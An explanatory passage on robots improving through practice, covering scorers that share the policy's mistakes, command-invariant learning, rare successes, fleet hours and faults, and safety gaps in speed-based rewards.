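The combination works best when the scorer detects the policy's mistakes. Suppose a robot that should open the middle drawer opens the upper one in 20 of 100 attempts. If the scorer wrongly accepts a random tenth of these failures, only two attempts earn a false reward. But if the scorer confuses the two drawers for the same reason as the policy, it may accept nearly all 20. Practice will then reinforce the mistake, as it did with Robometer's scores in the drawer experiments.

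Policies and scorers may share mistakes because they often start from similar models. In π∗0.6, for example, both the policy and the value function began as versions of Google's Gemma 3. Human success labels reduce this risk, since a person who knows which drawer the command named will mark the attempt as a failure if the robot opens the wrong one, even if both models confuse the two.

Labels don't help a robot much with learning language if the command never changes. A robot that practises only "open the middle drawer" can learn to ignore the words, just as a policy can when each scene always comes with the same task. The value function can ignore them too, because the images are enough to predict success. The robots in *Learning from Fleet Experience* practised each task separately, so their success rates of 93% to 99% are evidence of great skill at known tasks but don't measure how they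 would respond to a different command in the same scene. Practising several commands in each scene should help if the scorer can tell the commands apart.

### Tasks the robot never completes

Practice can reinforce only what the robot does at least occasionally. In 300 attempts, a robot that succeeds 1% of the time has a 95% chance of at least one success, but a robot that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts has only a 3% chance. Without a success, a method that copies the robot's own successes has nothing to copy. A low initial success rate can be enough, though. Wu and colleagues' robot pulled the tissue out of its box in only 5 of 60 test attempts before practice and in 53 afterwards.

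A reward for progress can help before the first success, because it is higher for a robot that has reached the door handle than for one that has not. ReWiND learned its new simulated tasks this way. But ReWiND couldn't correct a policy that confidently did the wrong task, partly because its training on real robots penalised large changes to the policy.

Amin and colleagues say that their robots explore very little. The robots depend on randomness in the policy's movements and on human corrections to find new solutions. A correction can show the robot a step it would never have found alone, but somebody has to demonstrate that step, and practice was supposed to reduce the need for demonstrations.

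### Robot hours, resets and safety

In one day of practice, 96 robots made 9,834 attempts over 660 robot-hours, while operators labelled the attempts and reset the scenes. If labelling and resetting took 30 seconds per attempt, the operators would have worked about 82 hours in total for a single task. There were also 30 faults, including network failures and problems with joints and batteries. The system restarted failed robots individually while the others continued, so the robots lost only 1.3% of their time to faults. If every fault had stopped the whole fleet for ten minutes, the robots would have made about a quarter fewer attempts.

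Practice also puts people and property at risk, because the policy still makes mistakes. In the 96-robot run, operators watched for danger. Wang and colleagues' robots cut fruit and pour hot water, but they write that their method does not explicitly account for safety.

A reward for finishing quickly contains no penalty for a near miss. If a robot swings a kettle close to somebody's hand and still serves the tea on time, the attempt counts as a success, and training may make that movement more likely. *Physical AI* recommends that researchers report safety incidents and how often people intervened, as well as success rates. But the robot could learn to avoid near misses only if they also lowered its reward.
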